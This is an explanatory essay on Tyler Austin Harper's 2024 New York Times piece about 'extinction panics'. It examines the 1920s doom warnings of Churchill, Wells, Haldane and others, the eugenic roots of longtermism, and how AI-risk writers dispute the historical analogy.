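# Tyler Austin Harper's "extinction panic" essay and the dispute over AI risk

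## What Harper argued

Tyler Austin Harper is an American literary scholar and journalist who studies how people in the West have imagined human extinction. On 26 January 2024 The New York Times published his guest essay *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (some later references wrongly date it to 2023). Harper compared the fears of the 2020s, including the fear that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, with a wave of similar fears in the 1920s. He concluded that people should worry about such dangers but not panic.

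That question now has a much larger audience. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an "online panic" that followed a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Millions of people had just learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction.

Harper comes to the subject from literature. He finished a doctoral dissertation on extinction in British science fiction from 1800 to 1945 in May 2020, according to a profile by Bates College (2020), the liberal arts college in Maine that had just hired him to teach environmental studies. He was still an assistant professor there when the essay appeared and has since become a staff writer at The Atlantic, as MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Hires Three Staff Writers* reported. His interest also has roots in his family history. In a newsletter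 introducing the essay, published by The New York Times (2024), Harper wrote that he grew up beside Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. His grandparents refused to evacuate, and he has long wondered why they were not afraid.

### The occasion

The essay begins at a dinner after a talk on climate justice, where a student asked the speaker whether they would need to buy guns. The student assumed that catastrophe was close, that people would soon live behind walls and that Republicans would be armed, and she wanted to protect the people she cared about. The speaker suggested she think about growing vegetables instead. Harper tells the story because he thinks views like hers have become ordinary.

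Harper finds the same mood across the "polycrisis", a word for several crises that arrive together and make one another worse. Some therapists now treat climate anxiety, and some couples ask whether it is right to have children. Covid lingered while experts warned of worse pandemics. American politicians of both parties said the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East could lead to a third world war. Elon Musk, who had given $10 million to research on fertility and population decline, called falling population a bigger risk to civilization than global warming. Harper's most recent example is the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. He attributes the episode at least partly to a dispute over whether AI could soon threaten humanity with extinction.

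Not everyone accepts that "polycrisis" names anything new. The Cascade Institute's *Why so much is going wrong at the same time* recounts that the historian Niall Ferguson called it "just history happening". Ferguson and like-minded critics see the term as old alarmism, and trust counterbalancing forces such as market prices to contain the damage. Harper also sees old alarmism in the present mood, but he draws a nearly opposite lesson about what to do.

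### The terms of the dispute

An **existential risk** is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential, for instance through a collapse from which the survivors never recover. In the newsletter, Harper counts climate change, nuclear war, AI, pandemics and rising infertility among the existential risks that people now fear.

**Longtermism** is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to care a great deal about existential risk because extinction would prevent all future lives. But extinction would also kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough for most people to want to avoid it, whether or not they are longtermists. Harper never uses the word "longtermism" in the Times essay. He criticizes the view in a 2021 book review and in an interview he gave a month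 after the essay.

**Extinction panic** is Harper's term for a brief, intense period of pessimism about humanity's survival, marked by the conviction that the end is already settled. His historical argument relies on the way this fear rises fast and later subsides, while his moral argument relies on the conviction itself.

### How the argument runs

Harper starts from the observation that apocalyptic fear is very old, but spikes when science, technology or geopolitics changes quickly and fades once people have absorbed the change. This is a claim about how often and how strongly people felt that fear, but Harper does not try to measure it, for instance by counting books or newspaper articles. He relies on examples, and covers the 1920s in by far the most detail.

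Harper sees several similarities between the 1920s and today. People in both periods had recently lived through a pandemic. Those in the 1920s had also come out of a world war, while people today fear entering one. New machines unsettled people then too, and some writers already imagined robots that turned on their makers. Harper quotes prominent figures, including Winston Churchill and H.G. Wells, who thought humanity might soon destroy itself. The parallel is incomplete. The essay opens with climate change, which has no counterpart in his account of the 1920s, and he doesn't explicitly match that decade's dread of "corrupted" racial purity with anything in the present.

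Fear becomes a panic in Harper's sense only when it comes with a belief that people are violent, selfish and hierarchical, that survival is a fight over scarce resources, and that the species will therefore die by its own hand. Harper regards these as traditionally conservative ideas that the left has also taken up. His example, which he doesn't dwell on, is the student at the dinner, who was on the left and planned to arm her own side and wait.

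This emphasis on fatalism sits a little awkwardly with Harper's academic work. His book *The Paranoid Animal*, under contract with Princeton University Press, has a different story to tell about the years from 1800 to 1945, to judge by the summary in his Federalist Society biography. There, fatalism belongs mainly to the Romantic era, when writers pictured the end as an unavoidable natural catastrophe. After Darwin, writers came to see extinction as a risk that technology might reduce. Why, then, were the prophets of the 1920s so gloomy? The two accounts fit together if the fatalism had changed its object. A writer in 1924 could believe that humanity had the power to save itself from nature and still doubt that such a creature would use its power well. (Harper's dating has moved as well. In 2020 he told Bates College that people came to see humanity as a possible author of its own extinction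 after the atomic bombs fell on Japan. In the Times he has Churchill saying so in 1924.)

Harper objects to fatalism on practical grounds. Someone who thinks human nature makes self-destruction inevitable has no reason to try to prevent it, and Harper suspects that many people find this belief restful because it excuses them from acting. The prediction is partly self-fulfilling, because disaster becomes more likely if enough people stop trying to prevent it.

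This reasoning is sound enough, but the historical evidence for it is thinner. Harper says only that it is "worth asking" whether the gloom of the 1920s was partly self-fulfilling, and he names no decision that anyone failed to take because of it. One of his own examples is hard to reconcile with the idea that dark warnings paralyse people. Less than a year after Churchill warned of new horrors from poison gas, governments signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Harper rightly cites the treaty as proof that action is possible. One possible reply is that Churchill's readers took his essay as a warning that disaster could happen, not as a verdict that it would.

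Harper therefore wants people to give up the certainty that the future is fixed and to act through public institutions. He complains that societies have handed space exploration, clean energy and AI to private companies and billionaires, and he asks for "ambitious, well-resourced government initiatives" and international cooperation. He distrusts the powerful in his diagnosis too, since he thinks elites create and shape many of these fears. Harper proposes no agency, law or budget, and he does not say what a government programme for AI would do. Still, his call for public action sets him well apart from critics like Ferguson, who expect existing forces such as the price mechanism to limit the damage.

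In the newsletter he adds the qualification that stubborn optimism, like fatalism, can be self-fulfilling. Presumably he means that people who are sure things will turn out fine see no need to act, and so do as little as confident pessimists.

### Worry and panic

A month after the essay appeared, Harper discussed it with Sean Illing on the podcast The Gray Area, in Vox's *A brief history of extinction panics* (2024). He covered the wilder predictions about AI and some problems he found more plausible, and he compared extinction panics with moral panics. A moral panic is a wave of public alarm over a supposed danger to society, such as drugs or a youth fashion. The underlying concern may be reasonable, but the panic exaggerates it. By this comparison, calling the fear of AI a panic implies that the fear is exaggerated but leaves open whether it has any basis.

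Harper's example of people who have gone from worry into panic is those who stop saving for retirement. It is a good example because the harm is plain. If the world does not end, they will be old and poor. It also shows why the difference between a risk and a certainty matters, since only near-certainty of extinction would justify stopping altogether. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone before she retires still has an 80% chance of needing the money (setting aside the ordinary ways of dying), so she should go on saving almost as before.

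Harper's definition of panic fits the student at the dinner much better than it fits many of the people who issue warnings about AI. Axios reports that the estimates of extinction risk that alarmed the public in 2026 were 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. A researcher who says 20% thinks survival is four times as likely as extinction. She may be badly wrong, and her number may frighten people, but she does not think extinction is certain, so by Harper's definition she is worried rather than panicking.

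### What Harper does not claim

Harper says outright that an echo of the 1920s does not make today's fears baseless, though some lines of his essay read like a debunking. He wants governments to take "A.I. and other existential risks seriously", which suggests he does not think the risk is imaginary. He traces some past panics to faulty or misread science and others, such as the recurring nuclear scares of the Cold War, to "all-too-real threats". A panic can therefore form around a real danger or a false one, so calling the fear of AI a panic does not settle whether the danger is real.

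Harper has since become more dismissive of the technology itself. In The Atlantic in June 2025, he argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not smart in any recognisably human sense. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* attacked this in 2026 as a misdescription of how such systems work. Harper did not make this claim in the Times essay, and his argument there does not depend on it.

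Harper also doesn't show that extinction panics return every hundred years, though the headline may lead readers to expect this. Besides the 1920s, he lists a panic in early 19th-century England set off by new theories in geology and palaeontology, the nuclear scares of the Cold War, and the fears of famine and overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s. He also mentions bursts of excitement over AI in the 1960s and 1980s. These dates don't form a regular cycle. He enjoys the coincidence of the round number (the phrase "exactly a century ago" appears in the newsletter), but he describes no mechanism that would make panics recur every century. His account of the causes implies there isn't one, because panics set off by rapid change would come whenever the change does.

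A more serious difficulty is how Harper uses the past. Late in the essay he writes that "today's problems are fundamentally new" and need new solutions. Shortly afterwards he writes that panics are often overblown and "our predictions simply wrong", and he points out that machines did not replace human labour as some people expected in the 1920s, and again in the 1960s and 1980s. He is arguing that because past warnings of doom failed, a present warning will probably fail too. That argument works only as far as the new case resembles the old ones. If the problems of the 2020s are fundamentally new, the failed predictions of the 1920s are weak evidence about them.

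Both statements can hold if the danger is new but the reaction to it is old. History would then be evidence of how readily people slide from fear into certainty, but it would be little evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is. That reading fits Harper's policy advice, but it fits less well with his remark that humans are not very good at foretelling doom, which looks like a claim about the odds.

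His own evidence also makes the record less one-sided than that remark implies. Harper credits the writers of the 1920s with foreseeing another great war and weapons much like the atomic bomb. In his account, they went wrong in predicting that such weapons would end the species. He qualifies even this at the end of the essay, where he observes that humanity is surviving the world those writers foresaw, "at least for now."

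## The warnings of the 1920s and what came of them

Harper builds his picture of the 1920s mostly from quotations. In an extinction panic, as he uses the term, people believe that the end is already settled, but most of the people he quotes did not believe this. In several of the works he quotes, the writer goes on to explain how people can avoid the disaster, and one quotation comes from a passage arguing that the danger is remote.

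### Churchill's warning

Churchill published "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" in a London magazine on 24 September 1924. In the text he reprinted in *Thoughts and Adventures* (1932), he argues that people had always been ferocious enough to exterminate one another but had lacked the means. Clubs were clumsy, and large armies were hard to feed. Modern states, credit, railways and science had removed those limits. He describes the campaign the Allies were preparing for 1919, with thousands of aeroplanes over German cities and new poison gases that only a secret Allied mask could stop. The armistice cancelled the campaign, but he warns that every country's war office had filed the research away and that the next war would start from it.

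The orange-sized bomb that Harper quotes comes from a series of questions Churchill asks about future weapons. Churchill also asks whether radio could guide explosives to a city in pilotless aircraft, and he is sure that laboratories are studying anthrax and plague as weapons. He writes that mankind now has the tools for its own extermination, but he predicts only that an evenly matched war "might" ruin the world and cause "an immeasurable diminution of the human race". If one side had a decisive scientific lead, he expects it would enslave the other.

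Harper finds little hope in Churchill's essay and quotes its last words, in which the First World War is "but a pale preliminary" to worse. In the full sentence, Churchill appeals for strengthening the League of Nations, which the victors had founded to keep the peace. He calls the League feeble but says it offers the only path to safety. In the preface to the 1932 book, he describes the essay as a warning of what "may easily come to pass" if civilization does not take itself in hand.

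The League's officials evidently took the essay to mean that something could be done. The historian David Freeman (2010) recounts in *Coalition Frustrated, 1934-1939* that they reissued it as a pamphlet in the United States and distributed more than 250,000 copies within two weeks.

Much of what Churchill feared came true. A second world war began fifteen years later, Germany launched pilotless flying bombs at London, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs, each more than ten times as powerful as the one he had imagined. His remedy, collective action through the League, failed. According to David Freeman, Churchill kept urging it when Italy invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) and again when Hitler annexed Austria, but Britain and France would not use the League. In 1938 Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that the League could not guarantee anyone's security.

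Harper suggests that the gloom of the 1920s may have been partly self-fulfilling. If pessimism did harm in this case, it was more likely Chamberlain's pessimism about cooperation than Churchill's pessimism about weapons, which was why Churchill wanted cooperation.

### Wells's missing condition

H.G. Wells had made a similar case three years earlier in *The Salvaging of Civilization* (1921). He compared the nations to naughty children in a crowded nursery, whose squabbles were tolerable until science gave them poisoned razor blades and bombs. He expected aircraft to reach a thousand miles behind the front and drop bombs "each capable of destroying a small town."

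Harper quotes Wells's prediction that events would carry humanity "surely and inexorably" to new wars and finally to extinction or some unimaginable degradation. He leaves out the sentence's opening words, "Without a great effort on our part (or on someone's part)", which make it a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted.

Wells wanted an armed world government and an education programme to make hundreds of millions of people loyal to it. He thought the League of Nations worse than useless, and compared it to a small rook-rifle given to a gardener who has to face a mad elephant. But he did not despair, because he concluded from the spread of early Christianity and Islam that such a change of mind was possible, and that it "may even probably be done".

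In Wells's account, repeated wars push civilization back into barbarism but do not kill everyone. The survivors may then find a new balance, or they may dwindle until an animal rival or a disease carried by rats kills the rest.

He correctly predicted another general war and the bombing of cities. He also thought society would decline unless people deliberately rebuilt it into a world state, but neither the world state nor the collapse has happened. This is the clearest failed prediction by anyone Harper cites, and it supports Harper's argument.

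Wells is weaker evidence for a sudden spike of fear in the 1920s. In August 1945, The Spectator reported that he recalled an essay, "The Extinction of Man", which he had published in 1894. He had also put atomic bombs into a novel, *The World Set Free*, before the First World War. The war may have given him a more anxious audience, but by the 1920s he had been writing about human extinction for about thirty years.

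### Haldane's holiday on the moon

The missing context matters most for the quotation from J.B.S. Haldane. Haldane, a biochemist who had fought in the trenches, wrote that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from annihilation. Harper presents this as agreement with Wells about where war was heading.

The next sentence of Haldane's *Callinicus* (1925) is about "the remoteness of the day when we shall use these forces". Scientists could break up a nucleus only by bombarding atoms with particles, of which perhaps one in a million hit. Haldane compared this to firing keys at a safe door from a machine-gun a mile away. To do better, they would need apparatus as small as an atom, and he saw no prospect of building it. He thought the problem could be solved, but expected it to remain unsolved when a successor of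 his was lecturing to a party on holiday on the moon.

Haldane did not think atomic weapons likely in any future that mattered to his readers. He badly underestimated the danger, whereas Harper's essay would lead readers to expect that he had exaggerated it. The first atomic bombs exploded twenty years later.

The rest of the book doesn't fit Harper's picture any better. It is a defence of chemical warfare, written in a brisk and rather cheerful tone. By Haldane's figures, mustard gas caused 150,000 casualties in the British Army, and about one in forty of them died, compared with one in three shell casualties. He therefore thought gas was the more humane weapon and wanted Britain to withdraw from an agreement against it that the powers had made at a conference in Washington.

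He did not think gas would wipe out cities either. In March 1918 the Germans had fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into an area near Cambrai about the size of central London, killing fifty people. He reckoned that the same bombardment of London would cause perhaps ten times as many casualties if the population had masks, while the same number of high-explosive shells would kill tens of thousands. He warned that an air raid much larger than any so far could ring a district with fire and kill many of the people inside, as later happened in several cities in the Second World War.

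The Spectator's *Chemical Warfare* (1925) called Haldane's book "gruesome", which is fair. Haldane expected more wars, but he thought that studying their causes scientifically could prevent them, as science had prevented most epidemics. He also advised the government to consider giving Londoners gas masks in the meantime, which he would not have done if he had believed humanity was doomed.

### Schiller's reply to the prophets

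Harper sums up the decade's mood by quoting the Oxford philosopher F.C.S. Schiller, who wrote that "our best prophets are growing very anxious about our future". The prophets Schiller had been reading were Haldane, in an earlier book, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *Tantalus* (1924), Schiller immediately answers them that there is "nothing novel in the present situation", since humanity has always known enough to wreck itself but never has. *What is the Future of Civilisation?*, a review in the Socialist Standard in May 1925, reported that he "pooh-poohs the gloom".

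Harper takes very similar comfort from history, arguing that nearly every generation has expected to be the last and the species is still here. This argument was already doubtful in 1924, when Churchill pointed out that people armed with clubs could not have exterminated themselves however much they wanted to. Their survival is therefore little evidence that people with more powerful weapons will survive.

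Schiller thought modern people were as cruel and foolish as their palaeolithic ancestors. He also thought civilized societies were breeding out ability, so that the race would decay even if it avoided war, and his remedy was eugenics. This dark view of humanity is part of what Harper means by a panic, and Churchill's opening claim that "the story of the human race is War" fits it as well. Harper's idea of a panic also includes certainty, which Schiller lacked. In his preface he calls the threatening evils "in no case unavoidable", and on his last page he supposes that humanity "may muddle along for a good while yet", which has held up best of all the forecasts here.

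### A play, a robot and a treatise

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920) is a different sort of evidence because it is a play. Its artificial workers, the robots, wipe out humanity, and Harper quotes a character who says that the robots know they are superior and hate everything human. That line doesn't show that Čapek expected this to happen. The play shows that people in the 1920s could imagine extinction by machine, but it gives no date or odds, so it would be a mistake to count it as a failed or successful prediction.

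By Harper's account, the Japanese biology professor Makoto Nishimura was so struck by the play when it opened in Tokyo in 1923 that he set out to build benevolent robots to protect humanity from dangerous ones. In 1928 he exhibited Gakutensoku, a large mechanical figure that could change its expression. It offered humanity little protection, but it was an attempt to act on the danger, and Harper thinks panic discourages such attempts.

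In *Social Decay and Regeneration* (1921), the detective novelist R. Austin Freeman did make a forecast. He argued that machines were turning from servants into masters. In the introduction, Havelock Ellis summarises Freeman's case that labour-saving devices create more labour, time-saving devices destroy leisure, and the whole process degrades workers, their products and society. According to Harper, Freeman thought it might end in annihilation. But the second half of the book is a plan for putting things right, and Freeman says in the preface that one reason to forecast a bad change is to see how far people can control it.

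Harper points out that machines did not replace human labour. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected them to, but according to Ellis, Freeman expected nearly the opposite, that people would have more work and that it would be worse. It is hard to say whether Freeman was right, because whether machinery has degraded people since 1921 depends so much on what one means by "degraded".

### What the Geneva Protocol did

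The Geneva Protocol, Harper's main example of successful action, banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons, and only between states that had joined it. Those states could still make and store the weapons. Many also reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so in practice the protocol was closer to a promise not to use it first.

Governments had made such a promise before. Haldane recounts that the signatories of the Hague Conference of 1907 renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas. They could still release gas from cylinders on the ground, as the Germans did in April 1915.

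The Protocol did not prevent the next uses either. Italy, which had ratified it, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937. Harper's statement that chemical weapons "were not deployed on European battlefields" in the Second World War is true, but it leaves out China and the gas chambers in which Nazi Germany murdered millions of people.

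Historians usually cite deterrence as the main reason the armies in Europe held back from using gas, since each side had it and expected the other to answer in kind. Haldane's book suggests two further reasons. Professional soldiers disliked gas so much that the British Army for a time stopped training every soldier to defend against it. Gas also did less damage than explosives to a city whose people had masks.

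The treaty may well have helped by giving governments a rule to cite. But the episode is better evidence that states can hold a terrible weapon without using it than that a treaty will stop them from using it. It also slightly complicates Harper's argument, because deterrence works by making people afraid.

### Were the worriers wrong?

In the Vox interview, Sean Illing objected that the worriers of the 1920s do not look foolish given the two decades that followed. Harper answered that they foresaw the weapons but not eight decades without a nuclear war.

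That is a good answer to Wells, who thought that only a world state could save civilization. It is a weaker answer to Churchill, who wrote about what might happen and how to prevent it, and it does not fit Haldane, who mistakenly thought the bomb was far away. It also does not refute Illing's point. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and anyone who read Churchill in 1924 and tried to prevent that war was worrying about the right thing, even though humanity survived.

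Whether these fears came true depends on which of three questions one is asking.

| What the writer feared or imagined | Did the technology arrive? | Did mass death follow? | Did extinction follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs that destroy a town (Churchill, Wells) | Yes, by 1945 | Yes | No |
| Weapons using atomic energy (Haldane) | Yes, far sooner than he expected | Yes, in two cities | No |
| More advanced gas warfare (Churchill) | Yes | Not on European battlefields in the Second World War | No |
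| Robots that rebel (Čapek, in a play) | Robots did, but not artificial people like his | No | No |
| Machines that degrade their users (R. Austin Freeman) | Yes, though the degradation is disputable | No | No |

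## Harper's case against longtermism, and the replies

The Times essay mentions only in passing one of the great fears of the 1920s, that humanity was breeding itself into decline. Harper had discussed it at length more than two years earlier in *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021), a review of Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk*, a history of the idea of human extinction. Moynihan worked with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

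Moynihan sees progress in how people came to understand extinction. He argues that for most of Western history they could not really conceive of it, because they assumed that God or nature would preserve whatever was valuable. Then fossils showed that species die out, and the mathematics of probability gave people a way to reason about disasters that had never happened. They came to see that humanity could vanish for good and that preventing this was up to them.

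Harper complains that Moynihan leaves out eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by controlling who has children. Harper says the word never appears in the book, although several of the writers it discusses were eugenicists. Harper thinks the omission is deliberate. For instance, Moynihan describes Haldane's hope of breeding better people as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution".

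### Eugenics as a rescue plan

Harper shows that many British intellectuals presented eugenics as a way to save civilization or the species. The physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world." Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern genetics, argued in 1926 that eugenics might stop civilizations from decaying. The doctor C.J. Bond thought in 1928 that people should "welcome the extinction of the degenerate race," by which he meant the poor. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself."

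Schiller belongs on the list too. Skodo (2015), in *Eugenics and Pragmatism*, calls him "passionately committed" to the movement and complains that scholars have overlooked it, so Moynihan is not the only historian to have done so.

The sentence Harper quotes from Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923) is not quite a statement of Haldane's own opinion. It says that civilization would have collapsed without ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the womb, because the "less desirable" were having more children. Haldane gives the sentence to an imaginary student writing an essay 150 years in the future, though he did take eugenic ideas seriously himself. Geneticists did not all agree about eugenics. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, a history that covers both Haldane and Fisher, describes the relationship between genetics and eugenics in their time as contested.

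Harper links these writers to the present partly through research funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found research centres on existential risk in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Elon Musk gave millions to each. A foundation run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz pledged more than $15 million to the Oxford institute, which closed in 2024. Harper sees Musk as the heir of "anxious British aristocrats" who were preoccupied with the decline of civilization. But the donations show only who paid for the research, and a donor can fear extinction without caring who has children.

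The intellectual link to eugenics is stronger. Harper argues that eugenics has returned under new names such as "bioenhancement" and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to improve human bodies and minds. Moynihan says near the end of his book that the way to the future is "the path of bioenhancement".

Harper could have added a more telling example from the 2002 paper in which Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Oxford institute, introduced the term "existential risk." Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among the dangers, because in some places intellectually accomplished people seemed to be having fewer children. The eugenicists had almost the same worry, although Bostrom expected other developments to make it irrelevant long before it could do much harm.

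Harper stops well short of calling today's researchers eugenicists. He had met Moynihan and found him thoughtful and modest, and he calls the aims of preventing extinction and leaving a livable world "laudable". He also rejects a much harsher attack by the philosopher Phil (now Émile) Torres. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), Torres wrote that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Harper called the article "rather hyperbolic" and the charge a stretch. (He took it to be about Bostrom's philosophy, whereas Torres was writing about longtermism as a whole.)

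Torres later argued more forcefully for a link between longtermism and eugenics. *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, begins with a racist email that Bostrom wrote as a graduate student in 1996 and repudiated in 2023.

### What a bad ancestry proves

Fisher also invented much of modern statistics, and his support for eugenics does not make significance tests work any worse. Similarly, whether an AI system could kill everyone depends on the system and the people running it, not on who first worried about extinction.

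Harper's review is mostly about whom to trust, and longtermism's intellectual ancestry matters more to that question. He points out that Haldane was a staunch anti-imperialist and that Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. Both thought eugenics would help to liberate people. Their good intentions did not stop them from supporting a bad cause. People who believe the whole species is at stake can come to accept treatment of living people that they would otherwise reject. American states sterilised tens of thousands of people under eugenic laws, and the collapse eugenicists had predicted never came.

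This is a better example of a harmful false alarm than any in the Times essay, but its moral is different. In the essay, the harm comes from fatalism, whereas eugenicists did harm through a remedy they were eager to use.

One longtermist, David Manheim, replied to Harper's review within a week. In *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* (2021), he accepted as "indisputable" that efforts to avoid existential risks have racist and eugenic precedents, but called it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics. He thought Harper's criticisms were reasonable but unoriginal, since other longtermists already agreed that the history was dark. But if they did agree, a book on that history by the Oxford institute's own historian was the natural place to say so.

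Moynihan does not seem to have answered the review himself. In the Hear This Idea interview *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, he objects in general to "suspicious" history, which people use to "delegitimise our current normative standpoints". He wants to show that some ideas have made clear progress. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an idea's bad origins refute it, but it doesn't justify leaving those origins out of the history.

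Another question is who gets to decide what humanity's future should be, because existential risks include the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and somebody has to say which futures would count as a loss. The eugenicist Anthony Ludovici faced the same question in 1926. He wrote that "the survival of human life in a desirable form" was at stake, and his answer included "controlled and legalized infanticide".

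Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) offers longtermists a possible answer. Belfield was replying to an earlier short book by Torres, not to Harper, whose review came out about six months later. He concedes many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but says that newer versions of longtermism avoid them. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for example, proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what it wants before altering human nature or settling much of space. If people then chose to stay as they are and remain on Earth, longtermists need not count that as a catastrophe.

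This is an improvement on Ludovici, but it leaves open the question of who would take part. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a co-director of the Cambridge centre, raised a similar question in a comment on Belfield's post. He was angry at Torres for calling colleagues white supremacists, but he granted that a field begun at elite British universities and around San Francisco Bay would probably miss important values if it remained concentrated there, and would lack the legitimacy to carry out its plans.

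### Are extinction panics elite panics?

In the Times essay, Harper draws on his distrust of elites to explain extinction panics. He writes that "one way to understand extinction panics" is as **elite panics**, fears that powerful people create and shape because they are anxious about losing their position as society changes. His examples are politicians, executives and technologists today, and eugenicists, Churchill and Haldane a century ago.

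*Doomerism as reactionary elitism*, a post on the American political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, calls the idea "a particularly sharp point" and extends it to the revival of fascist movements, which Harper does not mention. The post quotes Tom Buchanan in *The Great Gatsby* (1925), a rich man who has read that other races will overwhelm his own. Tom fits the theory well because he is at the top and fears that people like him will lose control. Many of the eugenicists fit it for the same reason. Bond, for instance, hoped that the elites would have more children.

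The theory explains the fear of a weapon less well. An atomic explosion that annihilated everyone would not threaten the privileged in particular, and Haldane was a socialist, which makes him an odd person to accuse of defending the social order. Harper replies that these men, despite their political differences, all believed that people are vicious and selfish. But a poor man can believe that as easily as a rich one, and holding the belief doesn't show whether he is trying to protect his status.

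With AI, the supposed motive is even harder to find. The executives who warn about AI are also building it, and it has made them richer and more powerful. Some of them may exaggerate the danger to impress investors or to win regulation that small rivals cannot afford, but that would make them ambitious, not anxious about losing their place. Those motives also wouldn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer whom Harper quotes, gave up a job at Google so that he could warn the public.

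People outside the elite also have these fears. Harper writes that "the public" was gripped by the fear of extinction in the 1920s, and that views like those of the student at the dinner are now commonplace. The online panic of September 2026 reached millions of people, most of whom had no high position to protect. Harper could say that this is how elites create a fear. That is a plausible account of where the public first heard of the danger, but it leaves open whether the researchers were right. Near the end of the essay, he makes the more modest claim that elites "often" foment extinction panics, which is much easier to accept.

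### A secular religion?

In the Vox interview a month later, Harper called longtermism a kind of secular religion in which only a permanent, cosmic humanity gives life meaning. Torres had made much the same comparison in the article Harper found hyperbolic, noting that Moynihan himself wrote of a "secularised doctrine of salvation".

Some longtermist writing gives grounds for this criticism. Ord describes humanity's potential as "vast and glorious". Bostrom and Tallinn hope that a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would remove or reduce most other dangers, which sounds a little like waiting for a saviour.

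The comparison is backwards in another respect. As Moynihan points out, a religious apocalypse has a meaning and usually leads to another life, while extinction would be an accident that reveals nothing. Believers in a religious apocalypse can trust that whatever matters will survive, but people worry about existential risk because they have no such assurance.

Harper's account of where longtermists find meaning is also doubtful. Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia* quotes the three claims that open *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill: people in the future matter, there may be very many of them, and people alive today can improve their lives. None of these requires humanity to last forever or leave Earth. Longtermists who add up the value of lives give a good life today the same value whether humanity dies out next century or survives for a billion years, although extinction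 would prevent later lives.

This arithmetic is troubling because future people so heavily outnumber the living. Current Affairs quotes a 2021 paper in which MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, suppose that 100 trillion people are still to come. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then be worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres finds it appalling that a benefit so small and uncertain could count as much as saving a million actual people. A person can share that reaction without thinking longtermism is a religion.

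### People now alive

Concern about AI can rest on the about eight billion people alive today instead of those 100 trillion, because human extinction in the next few decades would kill nearly everyone now living. The table multiplies the size of each group by two possible reductions in the chance of extinction.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only 8 billion people now alive | Expected lives saved, counting only 100 trillion future people |
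|---|---|---|
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 1 million |
| One percentage point | 80 million | 1 trillion |

If the achievable cut is minuscule, nearly all of the case depends on future people, and someone who rejects longtermism can reasonably spend the money on malaria nets. If it is a whole percentage point, the people now alive are reason enough to act. Belfield thinks the larger figures are closer to the truth, and suggests that good policies could reduce existential risk by 1–10%. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over a century. (That estimate includes disasters short of extinction, and most people now alive would die of other causes before the century was over, so it overstates the danger to them.)

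In the comments on Manheim's post, John Halstead made a similar argument against the charge of racism, saying that extinction would be bad for a great many non-white people who already exist. Manheim answered that the shift towards longtermism had drawn people and donations away from global health, which hurt the poor. He defended that choice but was uneasy about making it on other people's behalf. Both have a point, since preventing extinction would help the poor along with everyone else, but money spent on it is not available for medicine.

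Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports an impression that longtermists in the effective altruism movement now pay more attention to AI dangers that would not kill everyone. Harper, though he criticizes longtermism, gives "our survival" in the Times as his own reason for wanting public action on AI.

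## How AI-risk writers dispute the analogy

Harper wants governments to act on AI, and so do most **AI-risk writers**, people who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction and that this calls for action now. But they disagree with him about what the history of past scares shows. Two of the best-known, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, discussed the comparison with those scares in 2024. They were responding to a general line of argument, not reviewing Harper's Times essay.

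### Counting false alarms

In places Harper leans on the **track-record argument**, which treats the failure of past warnings of doom as a reason to expect a present one to fail. A political scientist, John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, makes it with far fewer reservations. After the First World War, he recalls, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Instead the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired. In Mueller's telling, the alarmists then moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and AI is what they have left. (His first example is a poor one, since the next war left much of Europe in ruins.)

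Several of the prophets Mueller quotes fit Harper's definition of panic better than Harper's own examples do. Besides Morgenthau, Mueller quotes Wells in the 1940s, saying that the end of everything we call life "cannot be evaded". By then Wells was a fatalist, which he had not been in 1921. Morgenthau was certain and wrong, and a forecaster who makes a mistake like that should lose a good deal of credibility.

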